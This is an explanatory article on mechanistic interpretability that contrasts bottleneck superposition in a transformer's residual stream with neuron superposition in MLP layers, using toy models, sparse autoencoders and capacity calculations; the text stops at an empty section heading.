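# Bottleneck superposition in the residual stream and neuron superposition in MLP layers

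## What are the two kinds of superposition?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. As it processes a text, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. The field of mechanistic interpretability uses these activations and the network's learned weights to try to work out what algorithm the network runs. One of the main obstacles is superposition, in which some part of the network represents more properties of the text than it has numbers to represent them with, so the properties have to share numbers.

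Superposition can happen in two places in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Bottleneck superposition happens in the residual stream, a vector that only carries information from layer to layer, when it holds more properties than it has dimensions. Neuron superposition happens in the hidden layer of an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), where the network applies a nonlinear function to thousands of separate numbers called neurons. There, the layer computes more properties than it has neurons. It helps to distinguish the two from the start because people often cite evidence for one as if it were evidence for the other.

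### One token in a transformer block

For example, Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, has 6.9 billion parameters and 32 layers. Its residual stream is 4,096 numbers long, a length called d_model, and it has 524,288 neurons in total, or 16,384 per layer (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*).

Suppose a model is processing the phrase "social security" and has reached "security". It first looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for that token. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that position, and every position has its own stream. The vector then passes through 32 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. Attention layers move information between positions, so the stream at "security" can come to include the fact that the previous token was "social". MLP layers work on each position separately. Each layer reads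 the stream through a linear map (a matrix multiplication) and adds its result back through another. After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

Leaving attention aside, an MLP layer changes the stream vector $h$ into

$$h' = h + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h) + b_{\text{in}}\big) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a normalization that keeps the numbers at a sensible scale, and the two $b$ terms are constant offsets called biases. The calculation has three steps.

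1. The linear read. $W_{\text{in}}$ has 16,384 rows of 4,096 weights, one row per neuron. Each neuron gets a weighted sum of the whole stream, plus its bias.
2. The nonlinearity. The function $\sigma$ acts on each of the 16,384 sums separately. Pythia uses GELU, a smooth relative of the simpler ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone.
3. The linear write. Each neuron has a column of 4,096 weights in $W_{\text{out}}$. The layer multiplies that column by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the stream.

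Step 2 is where something new can come about. Gurnee and colleagues give an idealized example: if $x$ is 1 when the last token was "social" and $y$ is 1 when the current token is "security", a neuron computing $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ is active only when both hold. No linear map can do that, because a linear map responds to each half of the phrase regardless of the other. The neuron's output column can then add a "social security" direction to the stream for later layers to use. (Pythia's attention and MLP layers in one block work from the same copy of the stream, so the attention head that fetched "social" would have to sit in an earlier block.)

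From here on, "neuron" always means one of the 16,384 numbers just after the nonlinearity. Some writers use the word for any coordinate of any activation vector, including the residual stream, and this causes a lot of confusion.

### Features, interference and sparsity

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being Python code or the current token ending the phrase "social security". No definition is fully satisfactory, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too broad, because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Counting only what humans understand is too narrow, because a protein-folding model may have learned chemical structure that no chemist has named. They use a working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently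 large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular. Gurnee and colleagues use properties that most humans would recognize. The lack of a precise definition matters because superposition is a claim about how many features there are.

The usual assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the activation vector is the sum

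$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_n w_n$$

The strengths $x_i$ may be complicated nonlinear functions of the text; only the step from strengths to vector is linear. A later layer recovers a feature by taking the dot product of $h$ with that feature's direction.

A space with $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the case where a model represents $n > d$ features, so some of their directions have to overlap. Suppose features A and B have strengths $x_A$ and $x_B$, and directions of length 1 whose dot product is 0.1. Reading off A gives $x_A + 0.1\,x_B$, so when B is present at strength 1, the reading for A is off by 0.1. This error is called interference. Elhage and colleagues also state the condition for superposition in matrix form, as $W^T W$ having no inverse, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions.

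Interference does less harm when features rarely occur together, so its effect depends on their sparsity. In the toy-models paper, a feature's sparsity $S$ is the probability that it is absent, so a higher $S$ means a rarer feature. If two unrelated features each occur on 1% of tokens, they occur together on about one token in 10,000. Most properties of text are rare (few tokens have anything to do with social security, for example), so features can share dimensions with little harm from interference.

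### Why the residual stream can be rotated and the neurons cannot

Writing a vector as a list of numbers requires choosing a set of axes, called a basis. Most choices are arbitrary, but a basis is privileged when something in the architecture makes its axes special. The main structural difference between the residual stream and the neurons is that only the neurons have a privileged basis.

Consider the stream first. Let $R$ be any rotation of the 4,096-dimensional space. Multiply every matrix that adds to the stream by $R$, so that the stream now holds $Rh$ where it used to hold $h$. Then replace every matrix that takes input from the stream, such as $W_{\text{in}}$, by $W_{\text{in}}R^T$. The neurons get

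$$W_{\text{in}} R^T R h = W_{\text{in}} h$$

which is exactly what they got before, because $R^T$ undoes $R$. All the coordinates of the stream have changed and the model's predictions have not. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew the conclusion that the stream has no privileged basis. There is no reason in the architecture why its 17th coordinate should mean anything in particular.

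Normalization weakens the argument slightly, because standard layer normalization treats coordinates one by one in places. To check how much this matters, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained a model with a normalization that is the same in every rotated basis, then rotated the model at random. The loss, about 3.02 at baseline, changed by far less than it differs between two training runs with different random seeds.

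The same paper also reports that in trained transformers a few coordinates of the stream have values up to 20 times larger than any others. In a 200-million-parameter model with a d_model of 1,280, a typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outlier coordinates. If the axes were arbitrary, large values should be spread over many of them. Changing the normalization did not remove the outliers. When the researchers trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the layers, it performed as well as the original, but the outliers disappeared from the stream and appeared in the basis where the layers compute. The researchers tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. So the function the model computes has no preferred axes in the stream, but training can produce unusually large values along some of them.

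Unlike in the residual stream, the neuron axes in an MLP layer are privileged, because rotating the neurons' inputs before ReLU and rotating back afterward generally changes what the layer computes, unless the rotation only reorders the neurons. For example, if two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, ReLU gives 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives about 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead.

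Because MLP neurons form a privileged basis, it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to. A privileged basis gives training some incentive to align features with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, such as dice and poetry. An individual neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, which is a property of the whole space and can be established only by finding more features than dimensions. The word "polysemantic" has little use for the residual stream, because there is no reason to expect any one coordinate there to have a single meaning.

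### Storage and computation

The idea of superposition is older than the distinction between its two kinds. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a paper on extracting features from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the modern idea to work by Arora and colleagues and by Goh on embeddings, the vectors that represent words or inputs. Embeddings store information, and in the 2021 paper Elhage and colleagues named the transformer's equivalent a "bottleneck activation", a vector that sits between two larger ones. Their example was a 50-layer model in which each MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through the model, the stream has to carry information from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions to another 100 times as many. The corresponding figure for the middle of Pythia 6.9B is 64.

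Neel Nanda distinguished and named two kinds of superposition in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, which he put online in December 2022. Bottleneck dimension superposition occurs in spaces between linear maps, and he associated it with storage. He did not find it surprising, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions almost has to keep more features than it has dimensions. He associated neuron superposition with computation, meaning that a layer uses $n$ nonlinearities to process more than $n$ features.

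The two kinds differ in how interference combines. In the residual stream, the error in reading feature A is the strength of feature B times a fixed dot product, and errors from several features add up. Errors don't simply add inside a neuron, because its output is nonlinear. For example, if a neuron outputs $\text{ReLU}(\text{input} - 1)$ and two features each contribute 0.6 to its input, either feature alone produces an output of 0, but together they produce 0.2. Each feature's effect on the neuron therefore depends on whether the other is present, and this dependence carries into every later layer that uses the neuron. Nanda's intuition was that storage is easier than computation for this reason, but he said he had no idea whether computation is harder for a real model.

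The following year, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues restated the distinction as representational versus computational superposition. They described representational superposition as compression, in which the model has already computed a feature and only needs to recover it later. They also expected this kind in the queries, keys and values of attention heads, which are short vectors that each head computes from the residual stream. Queries and keys determine which positions the head draws on, and values carry the information it moves. In Pythia 6.9B, these vectors have 128 dimensions, compared with 4,096 for the stream. The paper also mentioned preliminary signs that attention layers compute in superposition across heads, so "computational superposition" is a broader term than "neuron superposition", although the two are equivalent for MLP layers.

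Later theoretical work makes the same distinction in slightly different terms. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) object that earlier theory had dealt with representational superposition, which serves only to pass information through a bottleneck, and set out to model cases in which superposition helps with the task itself. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) likewise describes networks that "compute in superposition". It also shifts the meaning of "polysemantic", applying it to networks in which each neuron helps compute more than one output feature. Neurons that respond to several things often also help compute several things, but the tests for the two properties differ.

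Bottleneck superposition in the residual stream does not imply neuron superposition in the MLP layers. Suppose an MLP layer in Pythia 6.9B detects 16,384 different phrases, with one neuron for each, and gives every phrase its own direction in the residual stream. The stream then holds at least four times as many features as it has dimensions, but the layer has no neuron superposition, and a researcher could interpret it one neuron at a time. If the layer instead computed more than 16,384 features, it would have neuron superposition, and if it also gave each feature a separate direction in the stream, the stream would have to be in superposition too.

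Nanda defines neuron superposition in terms of features "represented in neuron activation space", but a layer's neurons can represent features that the layer did not compute. The neurons take their input from the residual stream, which probably already holds features in superposition. One may be able to read "this text is French" off the neurons of layer 20 because an earlier layer computed it and the residual stream carried it forward. Neuron superposition in the sense used here means that the layer itself computes more features than it has neurons. Finding more features than neurons in its activations is weaker evidence of this than finding that the layer computes those features.

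### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions and there are more of them than dimensions, linear algebra alone can't find them, because any activation vector can be written as a sum of those directions in infinitely many ways. Sparsity supplies the missing constraint, because if only a few features are present on any one token, the right decomposition should use few directions. Mathematicians and neuroscientists had long studied this problem as sparse coding or dictionary learning, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* credits the toy-models paper with setting off the effort to apply these methods to superposition.

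The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small separate network that researchers train on activations they have recorded from the language model, whose own weights stay fixed. Let $a$ be one recorded activation vector of length $d$. The SAE has $m$ hidden units, or latents, with $m$ usually several times $d$ or more. Its encoder computes how active each latent is:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

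Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the latents:

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $m$ columns $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are directions in the model's activation space, and together they form the dictionary. The rebuilt vector is a constant plus a weighted sum of these directions, the same form as the sum of features given earlier.

Training minimizes a loss with two parts, averaged over many activation vectors:

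$$L = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty proportional to how strongly the SAE uses each latent. Raising the constant $\lambda$ makes fewer latents active per token but worsens the reconstruction. The penalty includes $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the length of the dictionary direction, because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some versions fix the lengths at 1 instead.

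A common variant replaces the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimizes reconstruction error alone. This lets the researcher choose the number of active latents directly. It also avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes in the activations of latents that should be on.

These formulas are the same wherever $a$ comes from. In Pythia 6.9B, $d$ is 4,096 for the residual stream and 16,384 for the neurons of one MLP layer, so a dictionary of 32,768 latents would be eight times as wide as the stream but only twice as wide as the neuron layer. Such an SAE has 32,768 directions whatever the activations look like, because the researcher fixes that number before training. A latent is therefore a candidate for a feature of the model, and the size of the dictionary doesn't measure how many features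 the model has.

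## How can the residual stream hold more features than it has dimensions?

The residual stream can hold more features than it has dimensions because the layers that read it are not purely linear. A neuron with a negative bias can remove small amounts of interference between features, as long as only a few features are present at once. A toy model small enough to check by hand shows each step.

### The ReLU output model

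Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so in the toy-models paper Elhage and colleagues invented some. Their input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature strengths, each of which is 0 with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A very small network squeezes this list into a vector $h$ of only $d$ numbers, with $d < n$, and then tries to recover it:

$$h = Wx \qquad\qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

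The first equation is the compression, and the columns of $W$ are the feature directions $w_i$. In the second equation, $W^T h$ takes the dot product of $h$ with every direction, which gives one raw reading per feature. The network then adds a bias to each reading and applies ReLU. The matrix $W^T W$ holds all the dot products between directions. Its diagonal entries determine how strongly each feature contributes to its own reading, and its other entries determine how much features interfere with each other's readings.

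Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimize the weighted squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$. The weight $I_i$ is the feature's importance, which stands in for how much the feature would improve a real model's predictions. The researchers also trained a linear baseline, which is the same model without the ReLU.

One experiment used networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. The linear network always kept the five most important features, each at right angles to the others, and dropped the remaining fifteen. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became rarer, it stored more than five, first by letting the less important ones share dimensions and eventually by putting all of them in superposition. The results were similar with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

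### Why the linear version keeps only the top features

For the linear version, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result on linear networks, which gives a loss of roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from features that the network leaves out or reads too weakly, and the second is the loss from interference. With five equally important features in two dimensions, keeping two at right angles and dropping three gives a loss of 3. Spreading five directions of length 1 evenly around a circle makes the first sum zero, but the interference comes to 7.5. Shorter directions interfere less but give weaker readings, and the total loss is lowest at a squared length of 0.4, where it is again exactly 3. Superposition can at best match dropping features here, and once the features differ in importance, dropping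 the least important ones gives a lower loss.

Making the features rarer doesn't help the linear version hold more of them. Leaving out a rarer feature adds less loss, but including it also causes interference less often, and the two losses shrink in proportion.

ReLU breaks the proportion. Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are present, and as $S$ approaches 1 the inputs with one feature or none dominate. Inputs with no features only penalize positive biases. When a single feature of strength 1 is present, the loss is

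$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2$$

ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so negative overlaps cause no error. Small positive overlaps also cause no error if the bias is negative enough to cancel them.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. If only feature A is present, $h$ is 1, so the outputs are 1 for A and $\text{ReLU}(-1) = 0$ for B, which is correct. If both are present, they cancel, so $h$ and both outputs are 0. Suppose the two features are equally important and each independently occurs at strength 1 with probability $p$. Sharing the dimension gives an expected squared error of $2p^2$, while using it for one feature and always outputting the average for the other gives $p(1-p)$. Sharing is therefore better when $p$ is below one third. Elhage and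 colleagues trained networks on this case while varying sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. The best solution switched abruptly between leaving out the second feature, representing both, and representing only the second.

### Five features in two dimensions

Networks trained to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions arranged them differently depending on their sparsity. When the features were always present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart.

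In the pentagon, the features A, B, C, D and E lie in order around the circle. Every direction has squared length $\ell$, and every reading has the bias $b$. If A alone is present at strength 1, its reading, $\ell + b$, should be 1. Its neighbours B and E each have a raw reading of $\ell \cos 72° = 0.309\,\ell$, which the bias should bring down to exactly 0. These two conditions give $\ell = 1.447$ and $b = -0.447$. C and D are 144 degrees from A and each have a raw reading of −1.171, so ReLU would set their readings to 0 even without the bias.

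| Features present | What the network reads |
|---|---|
| A at strength 1 | A = 1, the rest 0 |
| A and B at strength 1 (neighbours) | A = 1.447, B = 1.447, the rest 0 |
| A and C at strength 1 (not neighbours) | B = 0.447, the rest 0 |
| A at strength 0.5 | A = 0.276, the rest 0 |

The network stores five features in two numbers, yet it recovers a single active feature of strength 1 exactly. When two neighbouring features are active, each adds 0.447 to the other's output, so both come out too strong. The worst case is two active features that are not neighbours. They partly cancel, leaving each with $1.447 - 1.171 - 0.447 = -0.171$, which ReLU turns into 0, so the network misses both. The feature between them receives 0.447 from each, and the bias subtracts only 0.447, so its output is 0.447 even though it is inactive.

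The last row shows a different problem, which affects features at partial strength. A feature of strength $x$ gives a reading of $1.447x - 0.447$, so a half-strength feature reads as about 0.28 and anything below 0.31 reads as zero. No choice of bias avoids this entirely, because A's raw reading is 0.447 both when A is present at strength 0.31 and when B is present at strength 1. Binary features, which are either absent or at full strength, avoid this ambiguity, which is why Gurnee and colleagues argue that they compress better than continuous ones.

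The strengths in the toy data are continuous, so training settles on slightly different numbers. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, derived the best pentagon for inputs with exactly one feature present, at a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. It has a squared length of about 1.37 and a bias of −0.282. These values allow some interference so that weak features are read more accurately. A half-strength feature reads 0.40, which is closer to its true value, but a full-strength feature leaves a false reading of 0.14 in each neighbour.

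Two dimensions can hold far more than five binary features if the features never occur together. With $n$ directions evenly spaced around the circle, the same two conditions always have a solution, with squared length $\ell = 1/(1 - \cos(360°/n))$. A hundred such features need a squared length of about 507 and a bias of about −506, so the limit depends on how large the weights can get and how precisely the network can compute. Gurnee and colleagues point to a 2023 toy model by Henighan and colleagues that packed many more binary inputs into two dimensions, whereas the continuous features in the original experiments rarely went beyond five. They note that the comparison is confounded because the binary inputs were also mutually exclusive. Five isn't a strict limit for continuous features either. When only one feature is present at a time, Chen and colleagues calculate a loss of 0.048 for six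 features in a hexagon, against 0.069 for a pentagon that leaves the sixth out.

Elhage and colleagues found similar shapes when they trained a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured what fraction of a dimension each feature took up, and the values clustered at one half (opposite pairs), two fifths (pentagons), two thirds (triangles) and three quarters (tetrahedra). They suspected that this geometry is partly a quirk of the toy model. There is little reason to expect it in the residual stream of a real model, where features differ greatly in frequency and importance.

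### Alternating and simultaneous interference

The rows of the table differ in which of two kinds of mistake the network has to avoid, which Gurnee and colleagues call alternating and simultaneous interference. Alternating interference occurs when only one of two features is present and the network has to register which one. In the pentagon, an example is B's raw reading of 0.447 when only A is present. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are present and the network has to register both without, for instance, treating the combination as one feature at double strength. The readings of 1.447 for two neighbours and the missed pair A and C are examples.

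Nonlinearities such as ReLU and GELU handle alternating interference well, because they only need to separate high readings from low ones. Simultaneous interference is harder to handle. A's raw reading is 1.447 when A is alone and 1.894 when B is also present, and both should become 1. The 0.447 reading that B causes on its own should become 0. A bias can push the low reading down to zero, but ReLU has no upper limit, so it can't turn both higher readings into 1.

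Sparsity matters because it reduces simultaneous interference much faster than alternating interference. Suppose that A and B are independent and each occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens. If $p$ falls from 10% to 1%, the share of tokens with A but not B falls from 9% to about 1%, and the share with both falls from 1% to 0.01%. The benefit of representing a feature and the amount of alternating interference are both proportional to $p$, so making features rarer doesn't change the balance between them. Simultaneous interference is proportional to $p^2$ and becomes negligible. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the harm from simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a model uses superposition. That conclusion assumes a nonlinearity that removes alternating interference. The linear version of the toy model has no nonlinearity, so it gains nothing from sparsity.

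By the same reasoning, features that tend to occur together should be at right angles, while features that never do can overlap heavily. Elhage and colleagues tested this and found that networks gave orthogonal directions to features that always appeared together, where they had room, and tended to give opposite directions to features that never did. In language, phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors" can't end on the same token, so detectors for specific phrases can share dimensions without simultaneous interference.

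### From two dimensions to 4,096

Five directions in two dimensions overlap a lot, but random directions in thousands of dimensions are close to orthogonal. If each of a direction's $d$ coordinates is $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$ at random, its length is exactly 1. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of $d$ terms, each $+1/d$ or $-1/d$, which mostly cancel because their signs are random. The sum typically has size $1/\sqrt{d}$, which for $d = 4{,}096$ is 1/64, or about 0.016.

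Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are very unlikely to overlap much, so many directions can fit. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard bound in its proofs. The bound guarantees that about 28,000 directions fit in 4,096 dimensions with every overlap below 0.1. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions, to nearly 800 million.

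The interference from several features at once follows from the same cancellation. If $k$ other features are present at strength 1, the reading for A is off by a sum of $k$ overlaps with random signs, which has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{k} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

With 50 features present and 4,096 dimensions, this noise is about 0.11, compared with a signal of 1. In the formula, the noise depends on how many features are present, not on how many are stored.

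The number of stored features still matters, because each absent feature can produce a false reading. As an example, we can add up the squared errors of the readings when the stream stores 100,000 equally common binary features and 50 of them are present on each token.

- Storing nothing costs 50, one for each feature present.
- Giving 4,096 features a dimension each and dropping the others costs about 48, because nearly all the features present on a given token are among those dropped.
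- Storing all 100,000 in random directions of length 1 and reading them linearly costs about 1,220, because every reading, including those of absent features, has a squared error of about 0.012.
- Storing all of them with squared length 2 and reading them through ReLU with a bias of −1 costs about 2.4.

In the last case the noise also doubles, to 0.22, but the bias still removes any reading below 1. About 3 in a million absent features get a reading above that, which is less than one false reading per token. Nearly all the remaining error comes from noise in the 50 features that are present.

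This breaks down if too many features are present at once. With 500 present instead of 50, the noise for directions of length 1 would be 0.35, and about 8% of the absent features (more than 7,000) would give false readings on every token.

The calculation assumes random directions and unrelated features. Training can produce better directions than random ones, but real features also occur in related groups, so the errors may not cancel as well. Garg and colleagues consider the worst case, in which every possible combination of $k$ features must be recovered within a fixed error. If all the overlaps have the same sign, they add up to $k$ times the typical overlap instead of $\sqrt{k}$ times. With linear readings, the number of dimensions then has to grow roughly as $k^2 \log n$, where $n$ is the number of features stored. For 50 features present among 100,000 and an error below 0.5, the construction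 in their proof takes about 460,000 dimensions, over a hundred times as many as Pythia 6.9B has. They also prove that no linear scheme does much better, and that adding a bias and an activation function to each reading doesn't significantly change this.

The two estimates are compatible because one describes typical combinations of features and the other describes the worst combination. In the example with 100,000 features, the 50 directions that lean most toward A's each overlap with it by about 0.055. If those 50 features were present together and A were absent, the readout for A would still be about 2.8. A stream of 4,096 dimensions can therefore store 100,000 features only with large readout errors on some combinations, and superposition works to the extent that those combinations are rare in real text.

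Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to rebuild sparse vectors from few measurements, can recover $k$ active features out of $n$ from only about $k \log(n/k)$ dimensions. It searches for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values that is consistent with the compressed vector. A neuron only takes one weighted sum of the stream and applies one nonlinear function, so the stream's capacity depends on what this weaker method can recover.

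The exponential growth in the number of directions also overstates how much a wider stream can hold. If each feature occurs on a fixed share of tokens, the number present at once, $k$, grows with the number stored, $n$. Elhage and colleagues show that the number of features a space can hold then grows only in proportion to its dimensions, with more features per dimension when the features are rarer.

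### Where the filtering happens

In the ReLU output model, $h$ is a linear function of the features and the ReLU acts only on the readings. The output depends on $W$ only through $W^T W$, which doesn't change if all the feature directions rotate together, so a pentagon works equally well at any angle. The residual stream can be rotated in the same way.

In a transformer, the layer that reads the stream does the filtering. A neuron's row of $W_{\text{in}}$ corresponds to $w_i$ in the toy model, and its bias and GELU correspond to $b_i$ and ReLU. An attention head instead uses softmax, which turns its scores into proportions. Elhage and colleagues explained that they put a ReLU at the toy model's output because a real network applies an activation function when a layer uses the features to compute something. Until then storage is linear, so interference depends only on dot products, however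 many layers separate the one that writes a feature from the one that reads it.

The toy model reads each feature along the same direction it uses to store it, while a transformer learns the two directions separately. Garg and colleagues show that this gives a transformer more freedom than the pentagon suggests. Two features can have strongly overlapping storage directions and still be read perfectly, as long as the direction for reading each one is orthogonal to the direction that stores the other. The overlap between storage directions therefore doesn't by itself determine how much interference there is when a later layer reads the features.

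The toy model also has one output ReLU for every feature. To filter interference out of 100,000 stored features this way, a layer would need 100,000 neurons, and an MLP layer in Pythia 6.9B has 16,384. The residual stream can still store that many features, because each layer can read just the ones it uses and leave the rest for later layers. But a layer that uses more features than it has neurons has to filter several of them through the same neuron. Elhage and colleagues built a separate toy model that computes absolute values to study this case.

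## How can an MLP layer compute more features than it has neurons?

An MLP layer can compute more features than it has neurons if it spreads each feature over several neurons and uses each neuron for several features. No single neuron then identifies a feature, but the pattern of activity across neurons can if few features are present at once.

The neuron $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ from the "social security" example detects one phrase. Suppose it also has to detect "prime factors", so that it reads four features and computes

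$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_{\text{social}} + y_{\text{security}} + x_{\text{prime}} + y_{\text{factors}} - 1)$$

Its activation is 1 for either phrase, so its output column adds the same vector to the residual stream and a later layer can't distinguish the two phrases. A second neuron $n_2$ can resolve this if it reads "social" and "security" together with "credit" and "card". "Social security" then activates both neurons, "prime factors" only $n_1$, and "credit card" only $n_2$. A neuron in the next layer can pick out "social security" by computing $\text{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$, and $\text{ReLU}(n_1 - n_2)$ picks out "prime factors". The two neurons can thus detect three phrases, though they give wrong results on mixtures such as "prime security", which rarely occur in text. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this kind of sharing among compound words in Pythia.

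### The absolute-value model

To study shared neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. The inputs lay between −1 and 1, and the researchers varied how often they were 0. The network has a layer of ReLU neurons followed by another ReLU on its outputs. Because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, two ReLU neurons, one for each sign, can compute one absolute value exactly. When the inputs were dense, each neuron served one input. As the inputs became sparser, more of the neurons served several.

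One pattern turned up often enough in the weights for Elhage and colleagues to name it asymmetric superposition. Suppose a neuron serves the positive half of input $a$ and the negative half of input $b$. With equal weights it computes $\text{ReLU}(a - b)$ and adds the result to both outputs. Then $a = 1$ on its own gives the correct output of 1 for $a$ and a false output of 1 for $b$, and $b = -1$ does the same in reverse. The trained network instead used unequal input weights, such as 2 for $a$ and −1/2 for $b$, and reciprocal output weights, 1/2 for $a$ and 2 for $b$:

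$$n = \text{ReLU}\big(2a - \tfrac{1}{2}b\big), \qquad \text{output}_a \mathrel{+}= \tfrac{1}{2}n, \qquad \text{output}_b \mathrel{+}= 2n$$

When only one input is nonzero, its output is still correct, since $a = 1$ gives $n = 2$ and adds 1 to the output for $a$, while $b = -1$ gives $n = 1/2$ and adds 1 to the output for $b$. But the interference is now uneven, because the output for $a$ is wrong by 1/4 when $b = -1$, and the output for $b$ is wrong by 4 when $a = 1$.

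Another neuron, which is active when $a$ is positive and has a strongly negative weight to the output for $b$, corrects the large error. In this example, a weight of −4 is just enough to bring the false reading to 0, and a more negative weight does no harm when $b$ is absent, because the output ReLU sets negative values to 0. Elhage and colleagues describe this as turning positive interference into negative interference. Errors remain when both features are present. With the −4 weight and $a = b = 1$, the reading for $a$ is 0.75 and the reading for $b$ is 0, because the shared neuron adds 3, the neuron for the positive half of $b$ adds 1 and the inhibiting neuron subtracts 4. The motif saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron has another use, since giving each half its own neuron would otherwise take no more neurons.

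A network with fewer neurons than inputs is also a storage bottleneck, because all the information the outputs need has to pass through the neurons. Newgas (2025) argues in *Compressed Computation* that it is hard to distinguish computation in superposition from other ways of compressing a task in toy models whose hidden layer is narrower than their input. A task that requires many more outputs than inputs emphasizes computation more.

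### All the pairs of a thousand features

Hänni and colleagues study a task in which the layer receives $m$ binary features, at most $s$ of them present at once, and has to compute the AND of every pair. For $m = 1{,}000$ there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious solution uses one neuron for each.

Their construction instead connects neurons to features at random. Each neuron reads a given feature with weight 1 with probability $p$, and otherwise ignores it. Every neuron has a bias of −1, so it is silent when at most one of its features is present and outputs 1 when any two are. The AND of features $k$ and $l$ is the average activation of all the neurons that read both of them:

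$$\text{reading}(k,l) = \frac{1}{|\Gamma_{kl}|}\sum_{i \in \Gamma_{kl}} \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in S_i} x_j - 1\Big)$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of features that neuron $i$ reads, and $\Gamma_{kl}$ is the set of neurons that read both $k$ and $l$. If both features are present, every neuron in $\Gamma_{kl}$ is active and the average is at least 1. If only $k$ is present, a neuron in $\Gamma_{kl}$ is active only when it reads another feature that is present. The neurons in $\Gamma_{kl}$ share $k$ and $l$ but otherwise read different random features, so few of them are wrongly active on any one input, and averaging keeps the error small.

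For example, with 5,000 neurons and $p = 0.05$, each neuron reads about 50 of the 1,000 features, and each pair of features has about 12.5 neurons in common. The average readings depend on how many features are present.

| State of the pair | 2 features present | 10 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 1 | 1.40 |
| One present | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Neither present | 0.0025 | 0.10 |

With two features present, the layer separates true pairs from false ones well, using a hundredth of the neurons required by the obvious solution, which is one neuron per pair. With ten present, the gap between the average readings for true and false pairs narrows. Individual readings scatter around these averages because a pair typically shares only 12 or 13 neurons, and about two of the 499,500 pairs will share none.

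The table also shows that the method needs few features to be present at once. When one member of the pair is present, the average error is $p$ times the number of other features present, so a layer needs a smaller $p$ if more features are present at once. Halving $p$ halves the error. But a pair has $dp^2$ neurons in common, where $d$ is the number of neurons, so keeping that number fixed while halving $p$ takes four times as many neurons. This is why the widths that Hänni and colleagues prove include the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed in any reading.

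### What the logarithms hide

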